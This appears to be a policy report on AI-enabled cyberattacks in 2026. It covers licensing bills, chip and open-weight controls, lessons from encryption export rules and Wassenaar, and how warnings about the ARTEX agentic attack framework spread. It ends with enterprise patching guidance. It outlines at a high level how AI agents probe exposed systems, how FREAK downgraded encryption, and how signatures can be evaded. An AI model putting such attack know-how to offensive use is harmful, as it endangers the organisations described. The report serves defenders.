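Trahan and Republican lawmakers sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July. It focused on audits, incident reports and risk plans, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that Trahan also wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

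The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest because it covers models that a company uses only internally. A licence that applies only at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which began in a test environment. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the lag between closed and open-weight models holds, anyone will be able to download equivalents of today's best closed models well before then.

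None of these bills could stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. Licensing can delay a capability when an American company develops it first, which gives defenders useful time to work, but it can't keep the capability scarce afterwards.

### Chip controls and open-weight limits

Chip export controls act earlier, when a developer trains a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months. If Chinese developers have fewer chips, they may train their next model later or have less capacity to run it for customers.

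The controls do much less to stop someone from using a model that already exists. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in the UK institute's tests cost about $42, and a criminal can rent that much computing power. Chip controls may have lengthened the open-weight lag, though nobody knows by how much, and it has still shrunk since 2025.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. At hearings in December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang claimed he hadn't known about this.

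A government also has to decide early, because it can't recall a chip after export. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the United States may regret its chip sales if computing power becomes scarce. They suggest tighter limits on sales to countries outside U.S. alliances, especially in Southeast Asia, where Chinese developers are likely to be the real users of large shipments. Computing power matters to defenders too. When the White House reportedly delayed a wider rollout of Mythos, officials gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

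*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that AI is becoming more like malware than uranium, and that policy should focus on the places where people use models, such as cloud services. Providers of these services can check identities and watch for abuse, but they can't do either when a criminal runs an open-weight model privately.

A government could limit open-weight models in two main ways:

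- **Ban publication.** The United States could stop its own developers, but Chinese companies published the open-weight models that are best at hacking. Only China's government could have stopped them.
- **Ban use or hosting.** The United States could forbid American cloud companies to run a foreign model. Law-abiding users would lose it, including hospitals that need a model on their own computers, while attackers could keep their copies or use servers abroad.

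American export rules generally exempt published software and technology. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, applied to the weights of some closed models but not to weights that anyone could download.

A ban that covered only American open-weight models would also have a drawback abroad. The Stimson Center argues that poorer countries prefer open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and will use Chinese ones if there are no good American ones. A ban might still be reasonable if an American developer were about to publish a model much better at hacking than any open-weight model available, but it would make little sense for one that merely matched Kimi K3.1 Pro.

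### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried to control security technology before. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could sell it at home but usually had to weaken it for export. Netscape, for instance, made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for foreigners.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The United States relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption in 2000.

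The weak encryption remained in use long after that. Web servers had to communicate with both kinds of browser, so programmers had built the export option into the shared software, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK that took advantage of this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection with strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network changes the request to ask for the old export-grade encryption.
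3. The server still supports it and sends a weak 512-bit key. (This type of key needs to be much longer than Netscape's to be secure.)
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key.
5. The attacker breaks the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power, and can then read or change the traffic.

Because of a rule meant to weaken foreigners' security, roughly a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including American ones.

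Controls on AI models don't leave a weak option in other people's software in this way. The programs are also very different. The encryption program PGP was short enough for its author's supporters to export the source code as a printed book, while Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening. The comparison with PGP works better for open-weight models, which people can copy just as freely.

AI controls can still harm the country that imposes them. American companies use open-source software that foreign volunteers help to maintain. If those volunteers can't use the best tools to find and fix flaws, the flaws stay in American systems too.

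### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on a list of weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Each country then writes its own rules. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list, meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections so it can take data or run an attacker's commands. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

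The members tried to spare researchers by controlling the tools and knowledge for making and operating intrusion software, rather than the software itself. This didn't work well, because reporting a vulnerability normally includes explaining how an exploit works. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, security researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to warn a foreign software maker about a flaw, or even to discuss one with a colleague abroad. That year, legal uncertainty led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

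The department dropped its proposal and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technical information for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Revised American rules took effect only in 2022.

In the meantime, the controls did little to stop the spyware trade. Italy, a member, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and didn't withdraw it until 2016. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, isn't a member, though it largely follows the control lists.

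The June 2026 order had a similar flaw, since it cut off defenders along with everyone else. Lutnick partly corrected this in two weeks, whereas the Wassenaar members had needed four years. But he exempted only particular organisations. The Wassenaar members had exempted particular activities, which is fairer because such an exemption covers a lone researcher as well as a large company.

It would be hard to apply to AI models, though, because a government can ask a researcher afterwards why they sent an exploit to a software maker, but an AI company has to decide within seconds whether a request is for defence. The Wassenaar controls depended on dozens of countries and covered thousands of researchers. The June order needed the cooperation of only one company, which made it much easier to enforce as long as no other developer had a comparable model.

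### Why governments resort to crackdowns

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect more episodes like June's unless governments prepare. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear suddenly. If civilian agencies can't measure the danger and society has no defences against it, political leaders can only ban the model or accept the risk. Intelligence and military agencies will then find it easy to persuade leaders to ban it, and will tend to run the controls in secret.

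Such decisions also discourage honesty. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may keep quiet if telling the government could mean losing the product. Officials will then act on whatever information happens to reach them, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight".

Events in 2026 support much of this. The government kept its testing framework secret, gave the NSA the job of deciding which models are dangerous, and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The controls on Fable 5 also fit the streetlight description. Officials acted on one company's report about one model, while other models that could apparently do the same things stayed available.

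But a lack of expertise may not have been the main cause in June. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it had no agreed standard for deciding how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed judging a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first criterion.

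Politics is another possible cause of the order. The Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. If so, better tests would not have prevented the order, although a published standard would have made it harder to defend.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins underestimate how long patching can take. They describe Mythos as fairly easy to deal with because a few weeks' head start might have been enough for software makers to patch their products. That was roughly true for Mozilla, but thousands of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November. These delays strengthen their case for building defences in advance.

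They recommend starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI and hiring more staff there. They also want tests designed for open-weight models, in which testers assume that attackers will remove the safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart have already assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3. Such a test gives the United States no power over a Chinese company's release, so its main use is to warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do.

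## How warnings work and when they help

A test of a Chinese model or an alert about a new attack tool helps only if someone who runs a computer system learns of the danger and changes something. Governments and AI companies published many warnings about AI-enabled attacks in 2026, and most were right about the danger. There is much less evidence that organisations acted on them.

### From evidence to a changed system

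A warning has to get through five steps, and it can be delayed or lost at each one:

1. Researchers find that a model can carry out an attack, or a victim notices a real one. Testers can misjudge how soon a capability will arrive, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and victims often keep attacks to themselves.
2. Officials assess whether the evidence points to a wider danger. They may need several cases to tell a new method from one unusual criminal.
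3. An agency or company publishes an alert, after agreeing the wording with its partners and removing anything that would help attackers.
4. Managers at each organisation decide what to do. The alert may reach only a technician who can't spend money or shut down a service.
5. Staff change the system. In a factory or water utility, they may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

The alerts that the NHS sent out before WannaCry failed at the last two steps. With ARTEX, the agentic attack framework, the earlier steps were slow as well:

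| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Attackers are using ARTEX by this month at the latest |
| 8 October | The developer acknowledges the misuse, and removes the code by the end of the month |
| 22 October | The European Commission detects an attack on its systems |
| 6 November | Microsoft describes attacks on financial companies |
| 13 November | The FBI publishes an alert |
| 19 November | The Commission publicly confirms its attack |
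| 24 November | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes advice |
| 1 December | CISA publishes advice |

The FBI's alert (reprinted in Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026) came about three months after the first known misuse and three weeks after the European Commission noticed its attack. A Commission spokesman said that publicising defensive measures could have made them less effective (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). That is a fair reason not to make a public announcement, but a victim can also tell an agency in confidence, and the agency can warn others without naming the victim. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the FBI's Countershift campaign as partly an attempt to speed up such reporting.

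Waiting made the alert more informative. By 13 November the FBI could list the industries under attack and report that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours. It also knew which AI models the attackers preferred, as Greig (2026) describes in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. But most of the advice would have been just as valid in September. A short early alert followed by a detailed one would probably have helped defenders more.

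### Early enough

A warning is early enough if the recipient has time to decide on a change and make it before the attack. Cancelling a stolen password takes minutes, while replacing a legacy system can take years, so a warning that leaves enough time for the first can come too late for the second.

On 22 June, six heads of Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They didn't say what would happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models would be broadly available within the year. If so, they were right, because by early November anyone could download a model roughly equal to Mythos 5. The first known misuse of ARTEX came about two months after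 the statement. That gave organisations enough time to tighten logins and rehearse for an attack, but not to replace old systems, which the agencies also recommended.

On 27 August, more than 100 companies signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. This prediction was also right, but it gave defenders almost no time to prepare. The NCSC later dated the rise in such attacks to September.

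The NCSC published its Annual Review on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain might soon face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

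These statements are hard to reconcile, because most of the period since September had already passed by 3 November. One possible reason is slow reporting. The Annual Review covers the year to 31 August, as the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states, and victims may take weeks to work out what happened. The two statements may also refer to different things. On 3 November officials were asking whether attackers had begun to exploit the many newly discovered flaws, whereas the attacks the agency described on 24 November used older weaknesses. Attackers may have been using AI on these while leaving most of the new flaws alone.

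In either case, Horne was forecasting a rise that had probably already begun. The size of that rise is also hard to judge, because the agency gave no number. In April Horne had said that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had been fairly steady since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). An updated figure would make the forecast much easier to check.

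The NCSC's longer forecasts are more precise. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes several of them:

- It is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure between now and 2028.
- It is "highly likely" that Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028.
- It is "almost certain" that many systems will still be vulnerable to AI tools by 2028.

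In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent, so people can later check how often such forecasts come true. The forecast about states may prove too cautious, because Microsoft had already found Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX in an attack through the software company ConnectWise, according to Greig.

An earlier, less dramatic forecast was probably more useful. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a surge of software updates. The surge had arrived by November, and a company that had acted on the advice would have had the staff and procedures to install the updates.

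### Specific about who should do what

The Five Eyes agencies recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, dealing with legacy systems, restricting who can log in to what, and rehearsing for incidents. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". A board could agree with all of them and still not know what to do first or by when. The open letter has separate requests for ordinary organisations, security companies, governments and AI developers, but no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) points out.

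The NCSC's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway* is an ordinary technical alert about vulnerabilities in products that companies use to manage network traffic and remote logins. The agency warned that attackers were already exploiting two of the vulnerabilities and urged British organisations to deal with them promptly. An administrator can tell within minutes whether the alert applies, but an alert about active exploitation comes too late for the first victims.

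Specific alerts get more attention partly because they make it easier to judge whether acting is worthwhile. Suppose closing a supplier website for a weekend to patch it costs a company £20,000, and a break-in would cost £2 million. Patching pays if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. After a general warning about AI, the company can only guess whether patching would lower the chance by that much. If the company learns that criminals are attacking the product it uses, patching probably would.

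Officials sometimes withhold the numbers that would help with this judgement. CISA wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents". A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

The FBI's November alert was more specific than the summer warnings. The bureau addressed organisations with internet-facing applications, self-service portals, cloud systems and connections to suppliers. It also said that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as old employee applications.

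On 5 December the FBI added advice for security teams in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It explained that AI-driven attackers combine several minor configuration errors to take control of a network. It therefore advised teams to start with the errors on a path to critical systems, rather than working down a standard list ranked by severity. It also recommended isolating infected machines automatically, since people may react too slowly.

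The wording of that announcement may confuse some readers because a Trump administration order requires the FBI to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, but these attacks used cheap models and free software.

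### Credible, even from companies with something to sell

Many of the companies that signed the open letter had products to sell. SiliconANGLE notes that most of the security vendors on the list already offered AI security products, and OpenAI had its Daybreak programme. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo said that an AI developer releasing stronger models while warning of disaster could look "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, the campaign group Public Citizen accused the companies of asking for public help while lobbying against binding rules.

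The forecast was right despite these real conflicts of interest. The Five Eyes agencies had issued much the same warning two months earlier, and the attacks followed. Agencies also have interests, and the NCSC's Annual Review came with £130 million for two new defence programmes. A conclusion deserves more trust when organisations with different interests reach it than when only one does.

Commercial interest is more likely to distort the proposed remedy. The letter includes a lot of basic advice, but it repeatedly urges organisations to adopt AI for defence. The NCSC found that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A small company that still relies on passwords alone should fix that before it buys an AI product. Gallagher also thought the letter was too hopeful about factories and utilities, whose pace of repairs he called "glacial".

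The signatories could have made the letter more convincing by committing to something expensive. Anthropic announced its fund for open-source security the same month, but the fund provides only free use of Anthropic's own models.

AI companies can see misuse on their own servers that nobody else can, so it would be a mistake to ignore their warnings altogether. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes their reports of this misuse as marketing, but credits them with making the security industry more open.

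### Warning without helping attackers

Attackers as well as defenders can learn from a detailed alert. Naming a tool such as ARTEX does little harm once criminals know about it. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) quotes Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint as saying that criminals can get the frameworks free but are still working out how to run them. Publishing setup instructions would therefore be much more dangerous than naming the tool.

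Details that help defenders recognise an attack have a different weakness, because attackers can change them. On 5 December the FBI published about a hundred internet addresses connected with recent attacks, and noted that the word "artex" sometimes appears in the label that attackers' software sends to a website. Attackers who read this can remove the word. The FBI cautioned that they may alter these labels and that harmless services may later use the same addresses. It also described behaviour, such as rapidly adjusting failed requests, that attackers would find harder to hide without slowing down.

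In early December, US officials issued a warning with almost no technical detail. They urged organisations to move faster to newer cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about cryptographic methods now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The NCSC confirmed the threat and said it was separate from an attack Anthropic had published that week on another kind of cryptography. Skinner reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, also warned that AI could threaten current encryption standards, and that large technology companies called for faster adoption of stronger protection.

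Secrecy makes more sense for flaws in encryption methods than for most software flaws. A patch usually reveals the flaw it removes, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. But switching to a different encryption method reveals nothing about what was wrong with the old one, and an organisation can switch without knowing the reason. Starting early matters because someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them once a method of breaking the encryption exists.

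Secrecy still has drawbacks. Organisations can't tell which systems are most at risk, so they can't decide what to replace first. They also have to trust the officials, since outside experts can't check the discovery. Officials could publish a hash of their findings, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws, which would at least let them prove later what they had known. Spy agencies can also infer from even a vague warning that there is something to find, and that hint may be very useful when they have capable AI models to help them search.

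### Too many warnings

Within about a week at the end of November, agencies in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Germany published alerts about AI-driven attacks. Their similar advice is reassuring to a specialist, but a manager at a small company may see another frightening headline followed by advice they have heard for years. People who receive many warnings and suffer no attack may stop reading them, a problem known as warning fatigue.

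Unrelated events add to the confusion. The FBI's ARTEX alert came out during a series of disruptions, including a Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to flights. Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX. Some people may have assumed a connection anyway, then taken the alert less seriously when they learned that many of the problems were technical.

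Nobody seems to have measured how much fatigue the 2026 warnings caused. Fatigue is probably worst with general warnings, because recipients can't tell when the danger has passed or whether they have done enough. Recipients of an alert about a particular product are done once they install the patch.

### Whether anyone acted

The clearest responses came from governments. Britain tested frontier AI on its own networks in a project called DROMOS. Officials planned a four-week pilot but expanded it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems. According to Martin, the government also put £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million into Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Small businesses can get a 75 per cent discount on basic security certification. But the government had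 announced a £90 million cybersecurity package in April, two months before the Five Eyes statement, so the warnings may not have caused the later spending.

There is little evidence of how other recipients responded. About three weeks after the Five Eyes statement, the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarised it in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The open letter had more than 150 signatories by the time TechInformed covered it. Passing on or signing a warning doesn't make computers safer. Technology companies did release a record number of patches, but mainly because AI had found so many flaws.

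Many organisations also appear to have done little. In November the NCSC reported that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through vulnerabilities that had a patch. Canada's government did not say it might take some public websites offline to install patches until it had itself detected AI-driven activity. Otto concludes that the warnings had not come quickly enough.

This evidence makes warnings look less effective than they are. Agencies investigate organisations that suffered an attack, and those are more likely to have done nothing. The statistics leave out a company that patched in July and escaped attack in October.

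Governments can also turn a warning into an order. CISA's December advice refers to a binding directive that sets out how federal civilian agencies must prioritise security updates. A directive is harder for a manager to ignore than an alert, but CISA can't issue one to most hospitals or private companies.

For everyone else, agencies could at least find out which warnings work. Anyone can scan the internet for equipment with a known flaw, so an agency could count the vulnerable machines before an alert and again a week later. It could compare the change with that in similar equipment it had not mentioned, and repeat the test for alerts with different wording or deadlines. The open letter recommends that security companies measure their progress by how many organisations they have protected and whether the fixes work, and agencies could judge their warnings the same way.

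## Preparation in enterprises

A company that takes a warning seriously usually finds more to repair than its staff can handle at once, so it has to decide where to start. On 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range, the NCSC recommended in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that companies start with internet-connected systems, then deal with legacy systems, and then strengthen everything else.

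KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those below basic standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate. The NCSC didn't conclude that AI can break into any well-defended company. It expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, which leaves companies some months to prepare. It also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

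### How the attacks worked

The order makes sense given how attackers were using AI that autumn. On 24 November, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC described incidents in several sectors. Attackers pointed an agentic attack framework, most often ARTEX, at an organisation's internet-facing systems, and the framework tried one possible weakness after another. Martin reports that the frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, adjusted immediately after failed attempts, and cost little to run against many targets. Some attacks knocked services offline. Others gave the attacker a foothold from which people or AI agents could continue, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

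None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used hacking tools that a typical attacker already had. But companies had become much less likely to get away with a mistake. A forgotten key, a kind of password for programs, might once have sat on a public server for years without consequences, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

The attacks were also easy to detect. A framework that tries everything makes many requests, most of which fail, and monitoring software can pick up this pattern.

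To do serious damage, an attacker has to find a system it can reach, get in through a flaw or a login, move on to more valuable machines, and then steal or destroy something. A company can interrupt the attack at any of these steps, but it avoids the most trouble by keeping its systems out of the attacker's reach.

### Listing and removing exposed systems

A company with an incomplete list of its systems will leave the missing ones unprotected. An old test server, a supplier's login page or a booking tool that one department bought may stay online long after its users have left, and attack frameworks find such systems by scanning. KBY Technologies suggests naming an owner for every service that outsiders can reach, and marking the ones that the owner couldn't patch within a day.

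The list does not stop attacks by itself. Scanning from outside is cheap, and most of the cost is the staff time needed to find out who uses each system and what would break without it. The list also goes out of date. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust complains that vulnerability scans are often run only monthly, and in some cases quarterly.

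Taking a system off the internet stops an outside attacker at the first step, whatever flaws the system has, including ones nobody has discovered. *Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's NCSC, describes this as one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and operational technology.

A company can switch off some exposed systems. Employees need to reach other systems from home, and for these the British NCSC suggests either a login service that checks users' identities or a virtual private network (VPN), which lets users into the internal network only after they log in. Employees and suppliers then have an extra login, some old applications stop working properly, and the IT department must handle the complaints.

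A VPN also concentrates risk, because a flaw in it may expose everything behind it. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network made up 22 per cent of the targets when attackers exploited vulnerabilities, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in those devices. Moving 150 systems behind a VPN is still worthwhile for most companies, because one device is easier to watch and patch than 150, but they have to patch that device first.

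Legacy systems are the NCSC's second priority. If a company can't scan, patch or monitor an old system that is exposed to the internet, the company should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. Replacement can be very expensive when the system runs a machine or holds decades of records. A cheaper temporary measure is to disconnect the system from the internet and let only a few internal computers communicate with it.

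Some systems, above all websites, have to stay public. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* notes that attackers were widely combining two flaws in one such program, WordPress, barely three days after the flaws were disclosed. Companies can protect systems like these only by patching them quickly and limiting what an intruder can do after getting in.

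### WannaCry and the race to patch

Because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, its release starts a race. Defenders have to test and install it before attackers can use an exploit against them. In 2017 the victims of WannaCry lost this race although they had almost two months:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for a flaw in the file-sharing part of Windows | 0 |
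| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaks EternalBlue, an exploit for the flaw from the US National Security Agency | 31 |
| 12 May | Criminals release WannaCry, which uses EternalBlue | 59 |

WannaCry spread by itself from one unpatched computer to the next, without anyone having to open an attachment, and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office, the NHS was not a specific target. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm, and that evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" by registering a certain web address. The program had been checking whether that address existed, and it stopped spreading once it did.

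The NHS at first counted 45 infected organisations. But 603 were infected outside the hospital trusts alone, including 595 GP practices, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017). The Department of Health never found out how many more organisations lost access to records because they shared systems with an infected trust. The attack led to 19,000 cancelled appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, according to ICO's *NHS cyber attack*.

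*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. Total activity across all trusts didn't change significantly, perhaps because other hospitals took some of the patients.

All the affected organisations had the same weaknesses and could have fixed them with simple steps. Installing the patch would have been enough. Trusts that couldn't install it could have set their firewalls to block file-sharing traffic from the internet, which would have protected unpatched computers from infection by that route.

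### How fast each side moves now

Companies today would have less time. Figures on how quickly defenders and attackers act come mostly from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the problem but also the best data. Eclypsium quotes Verizon's 2026 report on how long organisations take to fix vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management tools, supplied more than a billion records for that report, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents the company's own analysis. Data on attackers come from VulnCheck and from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, whose figures appear in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

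| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a listed flaw completely | Eclypsium | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |
| Cases of a listed flaw still open after 28 days | Abbasi | 27% (2024) | 35% (2025) |
| Mean time from patch to exploitation | Help Net Security | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to its entry on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws | Garrity | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

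Mandiant's mean of −7 days implies that exploitation starts, on average, a week before the patch exists. This is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 80 days. Zero-days pull Mandiant's mean down, because attackers may have used them for weeks or months before anyone wrote a patch, while VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting long after publication. The average of 20 hours for April 2026 that IAPS cites is a third measure.

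The number of flaws that attackers exploit early is more useful for planning. Of the 495 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 23 per cent on or before the day of publication. Companies couldn't have avoided that risk by patching faster. But most published flaws never appear on the list. VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws for every 100 newly published.

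The sources disagree about the trend. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Garrity found that the number exploited within a month of publication had barely changed since 2024, even though the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent in six months. These data end in June 2026, a month before ARTEX appeared and about three months before the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise, so they can't show whether the pattern held afterwards.

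Defenders got slower in 2025, although they apparently did not work less. According to Abbasi, they closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the number still open after 28 days had grown from 31 million to 184 million over four years. This growth overstates how much harder the job has become for a single company, because the total also rises when Qualys scans more computers. A better indication is the figure CISO Platform cites from Verizon's report, that the median organisation had 16 of the listed vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 a year earlier.

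### Preparing for the patch wave

In spring 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, advised organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Software makers had put off dealing with weak code for decades, and AI was about to expose it all at once. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* describes the advice, which amounts to the following procedure:

1. Turn on automatic updates wherever the supplier offers them, preferably "hot patching", which repairs software without interrupting the service.
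2. Install the remaining updates on internet-facing systems first, then work inwards through cloud services to the company's own machines.
3. If there isn't time to update everything, do the internet-facing systems and then the most important security systems.
4. Rank the rest by risk, for example by whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how much damage a break-in would do.
5. Move a flaw to the front of the queue if attackers are already using it.
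6. Replace technology that no longer gets updates, or pay to bring it back into support.

By December the NCSC had become more demanding, and it now wants companies to patch systems that remain on the internet "within hours (rather than days)". CISA's directive BOD 26-04 gives American federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The deadline takes into account evidence of exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack and whether the system is public. Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported an average deadline of three weeks.

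Few organisations can meet such deadlines today. Even good security programmes leave 60 to 70 per cent of instances of the flaws on CISA's list unfixed after a week, according to CISO Platform. Those figures cover all kinds of machines, however, while the NCSC asks for updates within hours only on exposed ones. A company can meet that deadline if updates install automatically, but not if they have to wait for a weekly committee meeting to approve them.

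Fast patching stops an attacker from getting in through a known flaw, but companies have good reasons to test updates first. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A company can limit this risk by updating a few machines, checking them for an hour and then updating the rest, though that takes practice and good monitoring. The company should also be able to reverse an update quickly.

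Abbasi argues that no amount of extra staff will close the gap, and that companies need software that confirms which flaws matter and repairs them automatically. Qualys sells such software. The argument is still reasonable for laptops and standard servers, where a failed update is a nuisance, but it is much weaker for an unusual system that a factory or hospital ward depends on.

The patch wave has been less dangerous than its size suggests. Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed exploitation of only 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. A company that tried to install every update within hours would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was going to exploit. It should reserve such rapid updates for exposed systems and for flaws with evidence of exploitation.

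*AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, recommends that companies have other measures ready for when no patch is available, such as separating the vulnerable system from the rest of the network and monitoring it more closely. The firm also advises companies to test whether their procedure for emergency changes is fast enough. If only one manager can approve taking a website offline, and that manager is on a plane, the attackers gain several hours.

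### An exposure calculation

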